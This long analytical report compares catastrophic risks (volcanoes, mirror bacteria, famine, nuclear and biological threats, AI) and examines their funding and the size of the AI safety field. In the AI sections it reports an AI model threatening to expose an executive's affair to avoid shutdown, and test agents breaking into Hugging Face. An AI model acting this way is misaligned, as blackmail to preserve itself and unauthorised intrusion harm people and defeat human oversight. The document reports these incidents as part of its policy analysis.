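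Members have recently struggled even to hold a meeting. Their annual meeting in December 2025 was scheduled for three days, and countries had submitted more than forty papers, but it closed on the first day because members couldn't agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. Guthrie traces the trouble to Russian objections over observers, which have reduced the annual meetings to formalities since 2022. Members disagree about who may observe, inspect and refuse to trade, and an effective institution would need those powers.

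### Supervolcanoes

Volcanologists measure the size of an eruption by the mass of material it throws out. If m is that mass in kilograms, the magnitude is

M = log₁₀(m) − 7

Each extra point of eruption magnitude means ten times as much erupted material. Tambora, in Indonesia, erupted in 1815 with a magnitude of about 7, throwing out about 100 billion tonnes of material. The eruption killed tens of thousands of people in the region, and its sulphur cooled the planet by roughly half a degree, enough to ruin harvests in Europe and North America the following year. A supervolcanic eruption has a magnitude of at least 8. The last one was in New Zealand about 25,000 years ago.

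In a 2022 article in *Nature*, the volcanologists Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani used evidence from ice cores to put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption this century at about 1 in 6. In 2018, Jonathan Rougier and colleagues had estimated from the geological record that such eruptions happen about once in 1,200 years, which gives a lower chance of about 1 in 12 per century. They estimated that supervolcanic eruptions happen once in 17,000 years, or about 1 in 170 per century, with a plausible range from 1 in 50 to nearly 1 in 500.

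The one-in-six figure is not the probability of a global catastrophe as most researchers now define it. Another Tambora could cause terrible food shortages without killing anywhere near 800 million people. A magnitude 8 eruption might kill that many, though this is also uncertain. People survived the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, one of the largest known, and archaeological sites in southern Africa suggest that some lived through it without much trouble. They did not depend on grain shipped across oceans, so their survival is more reassuring about extinction than about modern food supplies.

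Cassidy and Mani contrast the hundreds of millions of dollars spent each year on planetary defence with the lack of any coordinated programme for large eruptions. On probability alone they have a strong case, since the figures above make a supervolcanic eruption about 700 times as likely this century as an impact by an asteroid wider than a kilometre. But astronomers can find an asteroid decades ahead and a spacecraft may be able to deflect it, while no known technique can stop a large eruption. Any comparison of the two budgets should look at what the next million dollars would achieve, which for volcanoes means how much it would improve preparation.

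Preparation can save many lives near a volcano. Before Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, Filipino and American scientists used portable instruments to forecast the eruption, and tens of thousands of people left in time. The US Geological Survey estimates that this saved at least 5,000 lives. Seismometers and satellite measurements would also give some warning of a supervolcanic eruption, but nobody has observed one, so scientists don't know whether the decisive signs would appear years ahead or only weeks. A volcano can also show signs of unrest for decades and then go quiet, and a government that had evacuated a large region for nothing would find it hard to evacuate it again.

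No global body has a mandate to organise preparation for large volcanic eruptions. National observatories watch their own volcanoes and share data voluntarily through a scientific association, but many volcanoes in poor countries have few instruments or none. Because ash can stop jet engines, a network of nine centres warns aircraft about it under international aviation rules. Governments pay for these warnings because airlines and their passengers benefit every year, but nobody has the same everyday reason to pay to prepare for a rare eruption that would ruin harvests on another continent.

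### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms share one form for the building blocks of their proteins and one for those of their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microscopic predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. If it could survive outdoors, it could infect people, animals and crops, and there would be no way to recall it.

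Nobody can make a mirror bacterium today. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that it might become possible, probably not for at least a decade, and published a supporting technical report of about 300 pages. Some of them had hoped to create mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a chemist at the University of Minnesota and one of the lead authors, had been working towards one and stopped. The group recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

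They acted before any institution was responsible for the risk. The BWC would prohibit a mirror weapon, but not a mirror bacterium that a university built out of curiosity, because that purpose would be peaceful. The World Health Organization deals with diseases that already exist. Laboratory regulators usually judge a proposed experiment by comparing its organism with known ones, and no known organism is like a mirror bacterium.

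Since then, scientists have set up a non-profit called the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and held conferences, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and another in Manchester in 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary moratorium, but this is not binding.

Much of the disagreement is about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules are not alive and can't reproduce, and some may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The scientists who issued the warning did not ask chemists to give up this work, but chemists who do it worry that later rules will cover it too. Some researchers also consider the danger speculative, since the evidence comes from isolated mirror molecules and from ordinary bacteria. They describe the evidence fairly, but the obvious way to improve it would be to build a mirror organism.

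This warning came in unusually favourable conditions. Only a few laboratories had the skills, no company was selling a product, and the pioneers were giving up a distant ambition rather than their livelihoods. Voluntary restraint will become harder to rely on as the techniques spread. If fifty laboratories eventually have the ability, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of trying, the chance that at least one tries within twenty years is 1 − 0.999^(50 × 20), or 63%. Someone with legal authority would have to be monitoring the work by then, and the long lead time gives governments a rare opportunity to decide who that should be.

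### Famine after any of several disasters

Volcanologists, astronomers and arms inspectors have no special knowledge of how to feed people when sunlight dims and harvests fail. The UN's food agencies do, but they relieve famines by moving food from places with a surplus to places with a shortage, which fails if harvests are poor everywhere.

A rough calculation suggests that, with planning, the world could get through two years of harvests 20% below normal with little hunger if countries shared what they had. Stocks usually equal about 30% of the world's yearly cereal consumption, and animals eat about 35% of it. The two poor harvests would leave a shortfall equal to 40% of a year's consumption. Stocks would cover three-quarters of this, and farmers could free the rest by giving animals a seventh less grain over the two years.

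If harvests instead fell by 60% for three years, the shortfall would be 180 units. All the stocks and all the animal feed would supply 135, leaving people 45 short, almost a quarter of what they would otherwise consume. They would need other crops and unfamiliar foods, such as seaweed or protein made by microbes.

Both results assume that food is shared, which may be the hardest part. During the food price rise of 2007 and 2008, several countries restricted rice exports to protect their own people and made the shortage worse for everyone else. Agreements to keep trade open could save as many lives as new foods, and they would also help in ordinary bad years.

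### All-hazards bodies

One answer is an *all-hazards body*, an institution responsible for catastrophic risks in general. It could plan for shared effects such as famine, take charge of risks no department wants, and watch for hazards nobody has identified yet. It could also compare risks, which a specialist in one hazard has neither the information nor the incentive to do.

But such a body would know less about each hazard than the specialists do, and would have to persuade departments with larger budgets to cooperate. It might drift towards floods and fires, because they occur every year. It could even increase the danger if other departments relaxed because somebody else was now responsible. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), America's general disaster agency, shows that such drift can happen. After 2001 its parent department turned its attention to terrorism, and FEMA was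 badly unprepared when Hurricane Katrina struck.

In December 2022, the US Congress tried to correct this without creating a new agency by passing the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The Act required the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, add a strategy for protecting civilians to the federal emergency plans, and test that strategy in an exercise.

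The RAND Corporation, which does research for the department, published the assessment in October 2024. It covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably continue to rise over the following decade. Human activity caused the increase, since asteroids and volcanoes were no more dangerous than before. The assessment is the only one of the three tasks that is clearly done. In March 2025 a presidential order moved more responsibility for preparedness to states and local governments, which can't reasonably plan for the loss of several harvests nationwide.

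Finland stockpiles supplies instead. Its National Emergency Supply Agency keeps at least six months' worth of grain, along with fuel and medical goods. It pays for them largely through a levy on energy, so it does not have to compete for money in every annual budget. If harvests fell by a quarter and trade stopped, six months of grain would cover the shortfall for two years. The stocks are useful whatever the cause of a shortage, and in 2020 Finland used its store of protective equipment in the first weeks of COVID-19. But that spring the agency also bought masks that were unsuitable for hospitals, and its director resigned.

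Finland built up these stocks because it has a long border with Russia and Finns remember war and blockade, not out of concern about volcanoes. Neighbouring Sweden, by contrast, ran down its grain reserves after the Cold War. Legislators who want an all-hazards body may therefore do better to offer voters protection against one danger they already fear, and make sure the supplies are also suitable for others.

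### How long volunteers can fill a gap

Where no institution has the task, a few committed people often do it without needing a mandate. Adamala and her colleagues warned about mirror bacteria. Guthrie has published reports on BWC meetings since 2006, which delegations with a single diplomat can use to follow talks they had no time to attend. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a small non-profit founded in 2017, studies how to produce food without much sunlight.

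Researchers can finish a warning in a year or two, and it remains useful even if they return to other work, but monitoring and preparation have to continue for as long as the hazard does. Suppose a group depends on a grant that comes up for renewal every two years, with an 80% chance of renewal each time. Its chance of lasting ten years, which takes five renewals, is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters appealed for $800,000 in 2025 to avoid cutting half of its programmes. Several independent funders would improve a group's chance of lasting, but few of these subjects have them.

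Volunteers also can't inspect a laboratory, requisition grain or order an evacuation. They can draw up a plan and look for a government willing to adopt it, as supporters of California's levees did before Hurricane Katrina created an opportunity. The volcanologists have the science for such a plan, but health and farm ministries that wanted to act on it would still have to decide which of them was in charge.

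## How AI risk compares with other existential threats

Like supervolcanoes and mirror bacteria, advanced AI has no international institution with binding powers over it, but people disagree far more about how dangerous AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks it is effectively zero. Anyone who calls AI the most neglected large risk should check whether the claim holds for a wide range of probabilities.

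### Estimates by hazard

Toby Ord's figures in *The Precipice* are one philosopher's judgement after years of study. The other figures in the table below are median forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics). The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The results on AI are from Hadshar, those on nuclear weapons from the Forecasting Research Institute, those on biology from Williams, and the totals from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

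| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Specialists: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Pathogens | 3.3% | 1.01% | 0.012% | 1.8% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events | 0.01% | – | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| All hazards | 16.7% | 6% | 1% | 9% |

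The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Many of them reasoned that a nuclear war would mostly hit the northern hemisphere and leave survivors in remote places. By these estimates, which danger is larger depends on whether someone cares mainly about extinction or about deaths among people now alive. The AI specialists' estimates don't lead to this split, because they gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than the 8% that the nuclear specialists gave nuclear weapons.

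*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that covered only AI. The survey had three versions of its question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and each went to a different group.

| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
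| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The medians are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could ruin humanity, so its probability can't be higher than that of all the ways combined, yet its median is twice as high. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* gives a worse example from the same survey, in which the researchers expected AI to match humans at every task by 2047 but not to be able to automate all human labour until 2116. It concludes that they weren't thinking carefully. That seems right, so the survey is better evidence that many AI researchers are worried than of how large the risk is.

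### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. If an AI system seized control of the world and left a million people alive with no say in their future, this would count under the definitions used by Ord and in the survey of researchers, but not under the tournament's question about extinction. Ord's category is also unclear. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that "unaligned AI" might or might not include a tyrant who uses an obedient system, or a system that destabilises nuclear deterrence as a side effect. If his 10% leaves these out, his estimate for AI as a whole should be higher.

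Ord says each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. The same critic finds even that range surprisingly precise for this subject.

The tournament recruited its experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so they were not a random sample of their professions either. Only seven biology specialists answered the final survey on pathogens. Williams warns against treating them as representative. Selection probably raises the specialists' estimates, since people who think a danger is negligible rarely spend their careers on it. But specialists also know things that generalists don't, and the figures alone don't show how much of the gap comes from that knowledge.

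The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to see who was right, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting what other forecasters will say. Hadshar reports that people who did this well gave lower estimates. Among the AI specialists, the top fifth put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all of them, but that top fifth was only five people. The superforecasters scored better than the experts because they were good at predicting one another, and they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small group who often discuss forecasts together, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with their colleagues' opinions.

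Different beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour across the economy would exist by 2070. The superforecasters raised their estimated probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered.) The specialists' estimate was still six times as high, compared with nine times before, so most of the disagreement must be about what such systems would do.

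Sceptics in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, that an AI system would have little reason to pursue people in remote places, and that humans would fight back and regulate. Others replied that a system might act first to prevent people from switching it off, that companies would hand over control because it was efficient, and that one success would be enough. Forecasters cannot settle these arguments by counting past cases, but for pandemics, counting gives them a starting point. Teams commonly estimated that a disease outbreak killing more than 1% of humanity within five years has historically had a 0.3% to 0.35% chance of occurring each year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Most then lowered their estimates because of vaccines and better surveillance. One team noted that estimates for nuclear war could differ tenfold or more depending on which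 past events it counted.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, over four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

### What has changed since

The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A later check of its short-range questions found errors by both groups, with larger ones by the superforecasters. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This suggests that both groups expected slower AI progress than has occurred when they estimated AI risk, though their error about a mathematics competition doesn't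 mean their extinction estimates were wrong.

No newer exercise compares the hazards as thoroughly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, surveyed before the discussion began. The question was adapted from the survey of AI researchers, but the audience answered it more than two years later, after a great deal of progress. They had also chosen to attend, were asked about "unimpeded" AI development, and picked from ranges instead of writing a number. The figure therefore mostly reflects who goes to such events and is very little evidence about the risk.

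In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reconsidered the main hazards in early 2024 without giving new numbers. He thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst emissions path now looked unlikely and scientists had narrowed their estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On pandemics, he weighed faster vaccine development against weak preparation for the next outbreak.

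Ord's view of AI was mixed. Language models learn much about human values from the vast amounts of human writing they are trained on, and they are not inherently *agents*, meaning systems that pursue a goal by taking actions. But the largest companies in the world had joined a race to build these models. Ord also expected that people would be able to turn them into agents. Developers have since done so, which removes part of the reassurance.

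### How the hazards differ

A probability does not show how hard a risk is to control. The table compares the features that matter most for that.

| | AI | Nuclear weapons | Biological threats | Natural events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | A few competing companies | Nine governments | Nature, laboratories, states, terrorists | Nobody |
| Private profit from the hazard | Very large | Mostly for contractors | Large, from legitimate biotechnology | None |
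| Warning events | Security breaches, no mass deaths | Two bombed cities, many near misses | COVID-19, laboratory escapes | Smaller impacts and eruptions |
| What outsiders can verify | Data centres, but hardly a system's aims | Declared material | Very little | Asteroid orbits |
| Speed | Disputed | Under an hour for missiles | Weeks to months | Often decades of warning for asteroids |
| Binding treaty | None on catastrophic risks | Several, with inspectors for material | A ban without inspectors | None specific to them |

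AI is most like biology in its incentives, since most people who advance either technology want to sell something useful. In verification, the most capable AI systems are currently closer to nuclear material, because training them takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and an inspector could in principle count the chips. But a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, and nobody can measure its goals. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh notes that only 20% of surveyed AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that users in 2028 would know the true reasons for a typical leading system's decisions.

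Warnings about AI used to come from arguments and laboratory tests. Leigh describes a test in which Anthropic, an AI company, gave a model access to a fictional firm's email. The model discovered that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to shut the model down, and it threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Then, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part. Nobody died, so the incident is a much weaker warning than Hiroshima or COVID-19. But it is better evidence than a thought experiment that agents can do serious things their developers did not want.

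The hazards also overlap. Leigh cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which together killed nine people. He concludes that terrorists have been held back by a lack of capability, and that AI may supply some of the capability they lack. A pandemic that a terrorist designed with an AI system could be counted in either of two rows of the probability table. The Global Challenges Foundation does not treat AI as a separate catastrophe. Its 2026 list of global catastrophic risks includes AI only as an aid to military decisions, alongside weapons of mass destruction. This fits the foundation's concern with war between states, but leaves out accidental loss of control and misuse by civilians.

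### What the law covers

In a 2019 survey, Rhodes and Kemp described the development of human-level AI as "ungoverned" and called it the most neglected area of international AI law. Related subjects were not much better covered. Cyberwarfare had a non-binding manual endorsed by NATO members and an agreement among six other states. Talks on autonomous weapons had produced nothing because the great powers were not interested. Companies and researchers had done voluntary work instead, but only 15 of the 45 projects to build human-level AI that a 2017 survey identified were directly involved in safety research.

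The most important legal change since then is the EU's AI Act, which sets binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines. They apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but they exclude military uses, and a company that keeps a dangerous model for its own use may fall largely outside them.

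The other recent steps are voluntary. In September 2026, after their presidents met, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, and Washington also announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents. A few days later, six American technology companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to internal controls and outside auditors. According to the Associated Press, the accord leaves the companies to police themselves. An incident channel could be valuable in a crisis, as nuclear hotlines are, but it does not restrict what anyone does beforehand.

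The only international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence. No international body has the authority to inspect a data centre, license the training of a powerful model or order a developer to stop. Rhodes and Kemp's judgement therefore still holds for binding international law, but no longer for law in general, since some governments now regulate these systems at home.

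### Spending relative to risk

Dividing yearly spending by the probability of disaster gives a rough measure of how well the world funds its protection against each hazard:

spending per point = yearly spending ÷ probability in percentage points

A low result suggests neglect. The inputs are poor, so only very large differences mean anything.

80,000 Hours estimated that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. The rough mean given earlier for nuclear risk is $4 billion a year, and NASA's planetary defence budget, which covers asteroids, is about $300 million. Biological risk has no comparable total because the same laboratories also deal with ordinary disease, so the table uses the World Health Organization's core budget of $2.1 billion a year as a stand-in. This overstates spending by including work on cancer and tobacco, but understates it by omitting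 national spending on pandemics.

| Hazard | Yearly spending | Per point, Ord | Per point, superforecasters (extinction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $50 million | $5 million | $130 million |
| Biological | $2.1 billion | $640 million | $175 billion |
| Nuclear | $4 billion | $40 billion | $54 billion |
| Asteroids | $300 million | $3 trillion | at least $70 billion |

Ord put the risk from asteroids and comets at one in a million. The superforecasters gave no separate figure, so the last entry attributes all of the natural risk to asteroids, which can only overstate how neglected they are.

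AI ranks first on both sets of probabilities, although the superforecasters' estimate for AI is about 26 times lower than Ord's. The rest of the ranking depends on which set is used. Biological risk looks badly neglected on Ord's figures, but the superforecasters thought extinction from a pathogen so unlikely that biological risk appears better funded, relative to its probability, than nuclear risk.

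The AI budget figure is the oldest and least reliable input, and spending has certainly grown since, partly because governments have set up AI institutes. Replacing it with $1 billion, a deliberately high guess, gives $2.6 billion per point on the superforecasters' figures, still about a twentieth of the nuclear result. AI safety spending would have to reach roughly $20 billion a year to match the nuclear figure.

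AI is less clearly the most neglected risk if the aim is to prevent any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing one, so spending of $4 billion a year comes to $1 billion per percentage point of risk. AI gets $1 billion a year, or $470 million per point, about half as much. If nuclear spending is actually $1 billion, the low end of its range, it comes to $250 million per point, making nuclear risk more neglected than AI.

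A donor who thinks governments can't replace private nuclear funding should leave government money out of the comparison. Philanthropists spend about $47 million a year on nuclear risk, or $12 million per percentage point of catastrophe risk. Even the old AI figure of $50 million comes to $23 million per point, so AI is already better funded relative to its risk. On the superforecasters' extinction figures, however, AI is again more neglected, by a factor of about five. That donor's choice between AI and nuclear work therefore depends on whether extinction matters much more than other catastrophes.

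These ratios also leave out how much good the money would do, and a low figure for AI may partly reflect a lack of useful projects. Hadshar's report of how tournament participants would have divided extra resources offers a partial check. Given another $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both the experts and the superforecasters assigned the largest share to AI. When asked in the post-tournament survey to divide $50 billion, starting from no existing spending, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first. They evidently thought that nuclear risk deserved more money in total but that AI was further from getting its share. Their answers date from 2022 and become less relevant as AI safety budgets grow.

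AI safety spending is also often compared with spending on AI itself. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, most of it for data centres and equipment. A safety budget of $1 billion would be 0.14% of that, and the old figure of $50 million would be about 0.007%. The two kinds of spending differ, because data centres need expensive chips and some serve ordinary business computing, while safety research mostly needs skilled people. The comparison does show that the industry could afford far more safety work if required to. Jones's model would justify much more spending, but only if there were effective projects to fund.

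### Is AI still neglected?

The case for calling AI the most neglected large risk rests on these ratios and on the lack of binding international law. It is persuasive for people who give special weight to extinction, even if they don't accept Ord's 10%. It is weaker for everyone else, because a modest error in either budget can reverse the result if we use the superforecasters' figures for catastrophe.

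Others argue that since the events of 2026 AI safety no longer lacks attention, but that it does lack authority. The attack on Hugging Face gave people an example to remember, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the industry needed to pace its progress. OpenAI chose to pause some of its training after the attack, but no international body could have ordered it to. This view seems the more accurate description of late 2026. It also affects what a donor should fund, since another public warning adds little when everyone has heard the last one, while a workable plan for inspections might add a lot.

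Attention may not last, though. Many people in biosecurity expected COVID-19 to set off the usual cycle of panic and neglect, but Ord found that spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing from the start in Britain and worse in the United States. COVID-19 killed millions and still had little effect on preparation, so a security breach that causes no deaths may have even less.

Another complaint is that AI takes money and talent from threats with better evidence behind them. Nuclear war is possible with existing technology, and pandemics have killed millions within recent memory. Ord also saw funding for work on nuclear risk collapse just as the danger grew. But the MacArthur Foundation, whose departure caused much of that collapse, left because it doubted it could reach its own nuclear goals, not to fund AI. The complaint has more force for young researchers and for donors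 who compare all these risks, because the time or money they put into AI can't go to nuclear policy.

Some measures don't require choosing between AI risk and other threats. Ord recommends cleaner indoor air and sequencing machines that can detect unknown pathogens in wastewater. Both measures would help against a natural outbreak and against a virus designed with AI.

Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, and asked how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned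 about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that readers have a fixed amount of worry to share out. It is weaker evidence about legislators and funders, who have fixed amounts of time and money. A parliamentary committee that spends its only hearing of the month on extinction can't spend it on discrimination. Testing for this kind of trade-off would require records of hearings, laws and grants rather than a survey of people who have just read a few headlines.

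The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison with nuclear weapons and pandemics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but hospitals, banks and factories take years to adopt it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Regulators, courts and companies would therefore have time to learn from small failures. They also argue that a very capable system can still have little power, because people decide what it has access to. They regard existing estimates of the probability of extinction from AI as too unreliable to guide policy, which would make every ratio for AI in the table above unusable.

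The history of earlier technologies supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about adoption well. The Hugging Face attack poses a problem for it, however, because the agents did their damage during testing, before any cautious customer had decided whether to use them. They could reply that this was an ordinary security failure and that ordinary practice worked, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days and OpenAI then moved to contain the agents. How well that reply applies to future agents depends on whether they will be as easy to detect and stop.

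The two sides disagree less about what to do than their outlooks suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor favour better incident reporting, more research on risks and stronger defences where attacks would land, and most people who fear extinction want these too. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting who may build powerful AI, because it would concentrate control in a few companies or governments and leave society dependent on those few not failing. Someone who thinks one uncontrolled system could end humanity will see more merit in having fewer builders, just as ten laboratories with a dangerous virus are worse than one.

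## Whether a specialised AI safety community exists

If only a few companies build the most powerful AI systems, a lot depends on the people who check what those companies do. Roughly one to two thousand people now work mainly on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Their number alone doesn't show whether they form a specialised community, or whether that community is better placed than anyone else to reduce the risk.

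### Tests for a community

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how experts guide policy. In a 1992 article he described an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and a credible claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problems they work on, standards for judging evidence and a practical aim. In the Mediterranean, for example, marine scientists took posts in national governments and helped persuade them to cooperate to reduce pollution. Haas thought that an epistemic community, unlike an interest group, would withdraw from a debate if evidence undermined its beliefs about causes.

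His account suggests asking whether people in AI safety work on a shared problem, whether newcomers have a way to learn the work, and whether members publish their findings and criticise one another. A community could meet all these conditions and still be unable to reduce the risk, because it also needs money that doesn't come from the companies it judges, access to their systems, and the authority to stop something dangerous.

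The experts who developed nuclear arms control met most of these conditions. Emanuel Adler, writing in the same journal issue as Haas, describes how American strategists of the late 1950s and 1960s worked out that two rivals could both become safer by limiting their weapons, including missile defences. Some strategists joined the Kennedy administration, others discussed the idea with Soviet scientists, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences. The experts were not fully independent, since the US Air Force paid for much of their work at the RAND Corporation. The governments they advised owned the weapons and could agree to limit them, whereas AI safety researchers have to persuade companies that earn money from the hazard, or legislators who would first have to pass a law.

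People in AI safety broadly share a problem. They study how advanced systems could escape control or help someone cause mass harm, and how to prevent it. They agree much less about policy. Some campaign to halt AI development, while others work for AI companies, so Haas's condition of a common practical aim holds only loosely. Newcomers can train in university research groups or through fellowships such as MATS, which pairs them with experienced researchers for a few months.

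### How many people there are

The most detailed headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on an online forum. It estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance or campaigning. The same author had estimated 400 for 2022, including 300 in technical research. The 2025 figure is about twice the staff of the chemical weapons inspectorate and less than half that of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

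The author listed organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and then guessed how many people at each worked on safety. The technical list had 70 organisations, 67 of them still active, and the non-technical list had 49. Overestimates for some organisations and underestimates for others may partly cancel out, but the total will still be too low if the lists leave organisations out.

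The growth rate is less certain than the headcount. Going from 400 people to 1,100 in three years implies growth of 40% a year, but the 2025 lists include organisations that the 2022 estimate had missed. A curve fitted to the newer technical list gives 21% a year. That may be too low, because the author assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. The estimate counts Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010, for example, when the company was founded. The author agreed with a reader that the resulting estimate for 2015, about 50 people, was too high. For non-technical work, the post gives growth of about 30% a year, but it also reports that a straight line fits the data well. A straight line adds the same number of people each year, so 30% is an average.

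The number of people making AI more capable may be rising faster than the number working on safety. One reader of the post put that growth at 30–40% a year. If it is 35% and the number of technical safety researchers grows by 21% a year, the ratio of safety researchers to people making AI more capable will fall by about 40% in five years.

Another reader noticed that the author's estimates for past years had all risen between the two posts. The reader argued that if each new count keeps finding people the last one missed, the current figure is probably 50–100% too low, and the true total would be between 1,650 and 2,200. The rise is weaker evidence of an undercount than this suggests because, as the author pointed out, it came partly from a new assumption that organisations had always been their present size.

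There is better evidence that the count misses people at the companies that build frontier models. It includes 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader found the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind surprisingly small, and another thought that Google DeepMind's team had at least 40 people. The author conceded that many employees might work on safety part of the time.

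A newer count covers only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) says the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at the four companies, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

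The 2025 count has 105 people at the same four companies, including policy staff. Using Olson's figure instead would raise the total for the whole field from 1,100 to nearly 1,400. The two counts probably use different definitions, since OpenAI is unlikely to have gone from 25 safety staff to 200 in a few months. Mentat complains that Olson's number comes with no definition of what it measures. Someone who filters harmful requests to a chatbot and someone who studies whether a model is deceiving its developers may both have "safety" in their job titles.

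Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats an even lower figure from the film *The AI Doc*, which claims that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety. That is hard to reconcile with either count unless the film uses a very narrow definition. A total between 1,000 and 2,000 seems most reasonable, which is small for such a large industry but enough to support specialised careers.

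### Who employs them

Sorting the organisations in the 2025 count by type of employer gives roughly these totals:

| Employer | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 110 |
| Government bodies | 135 |
| Universities | 185 |
| Non-profits and small companies | 670 |

On these figures, only a tenth of the community works for the companies that create the hazard. Using Olson's numbers for the companies raises the share to more than a quarter. How independent the field is therefore depends a good deal on who counts as a safety worker.

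Staff at AI developers have the best access. They can examine a model during training, when a fault may still be easy to correct, and they know about incidents that the company never publishes. But their employer decides what they may work on and can dismiss them. Universities offer more freedom, but their researchers usually have to work with models that a company has released, and they can rarely afford to train a large one.

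Evaluators test models and review companies' safety claims from outside. The largest in the 2025 count were METR, with 31 people, and Apollo Research, with 19. Apollo studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Money is no longer an obvious constraint for METR. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough to employ 31 people for more than four years even at $500,000 per person per year.

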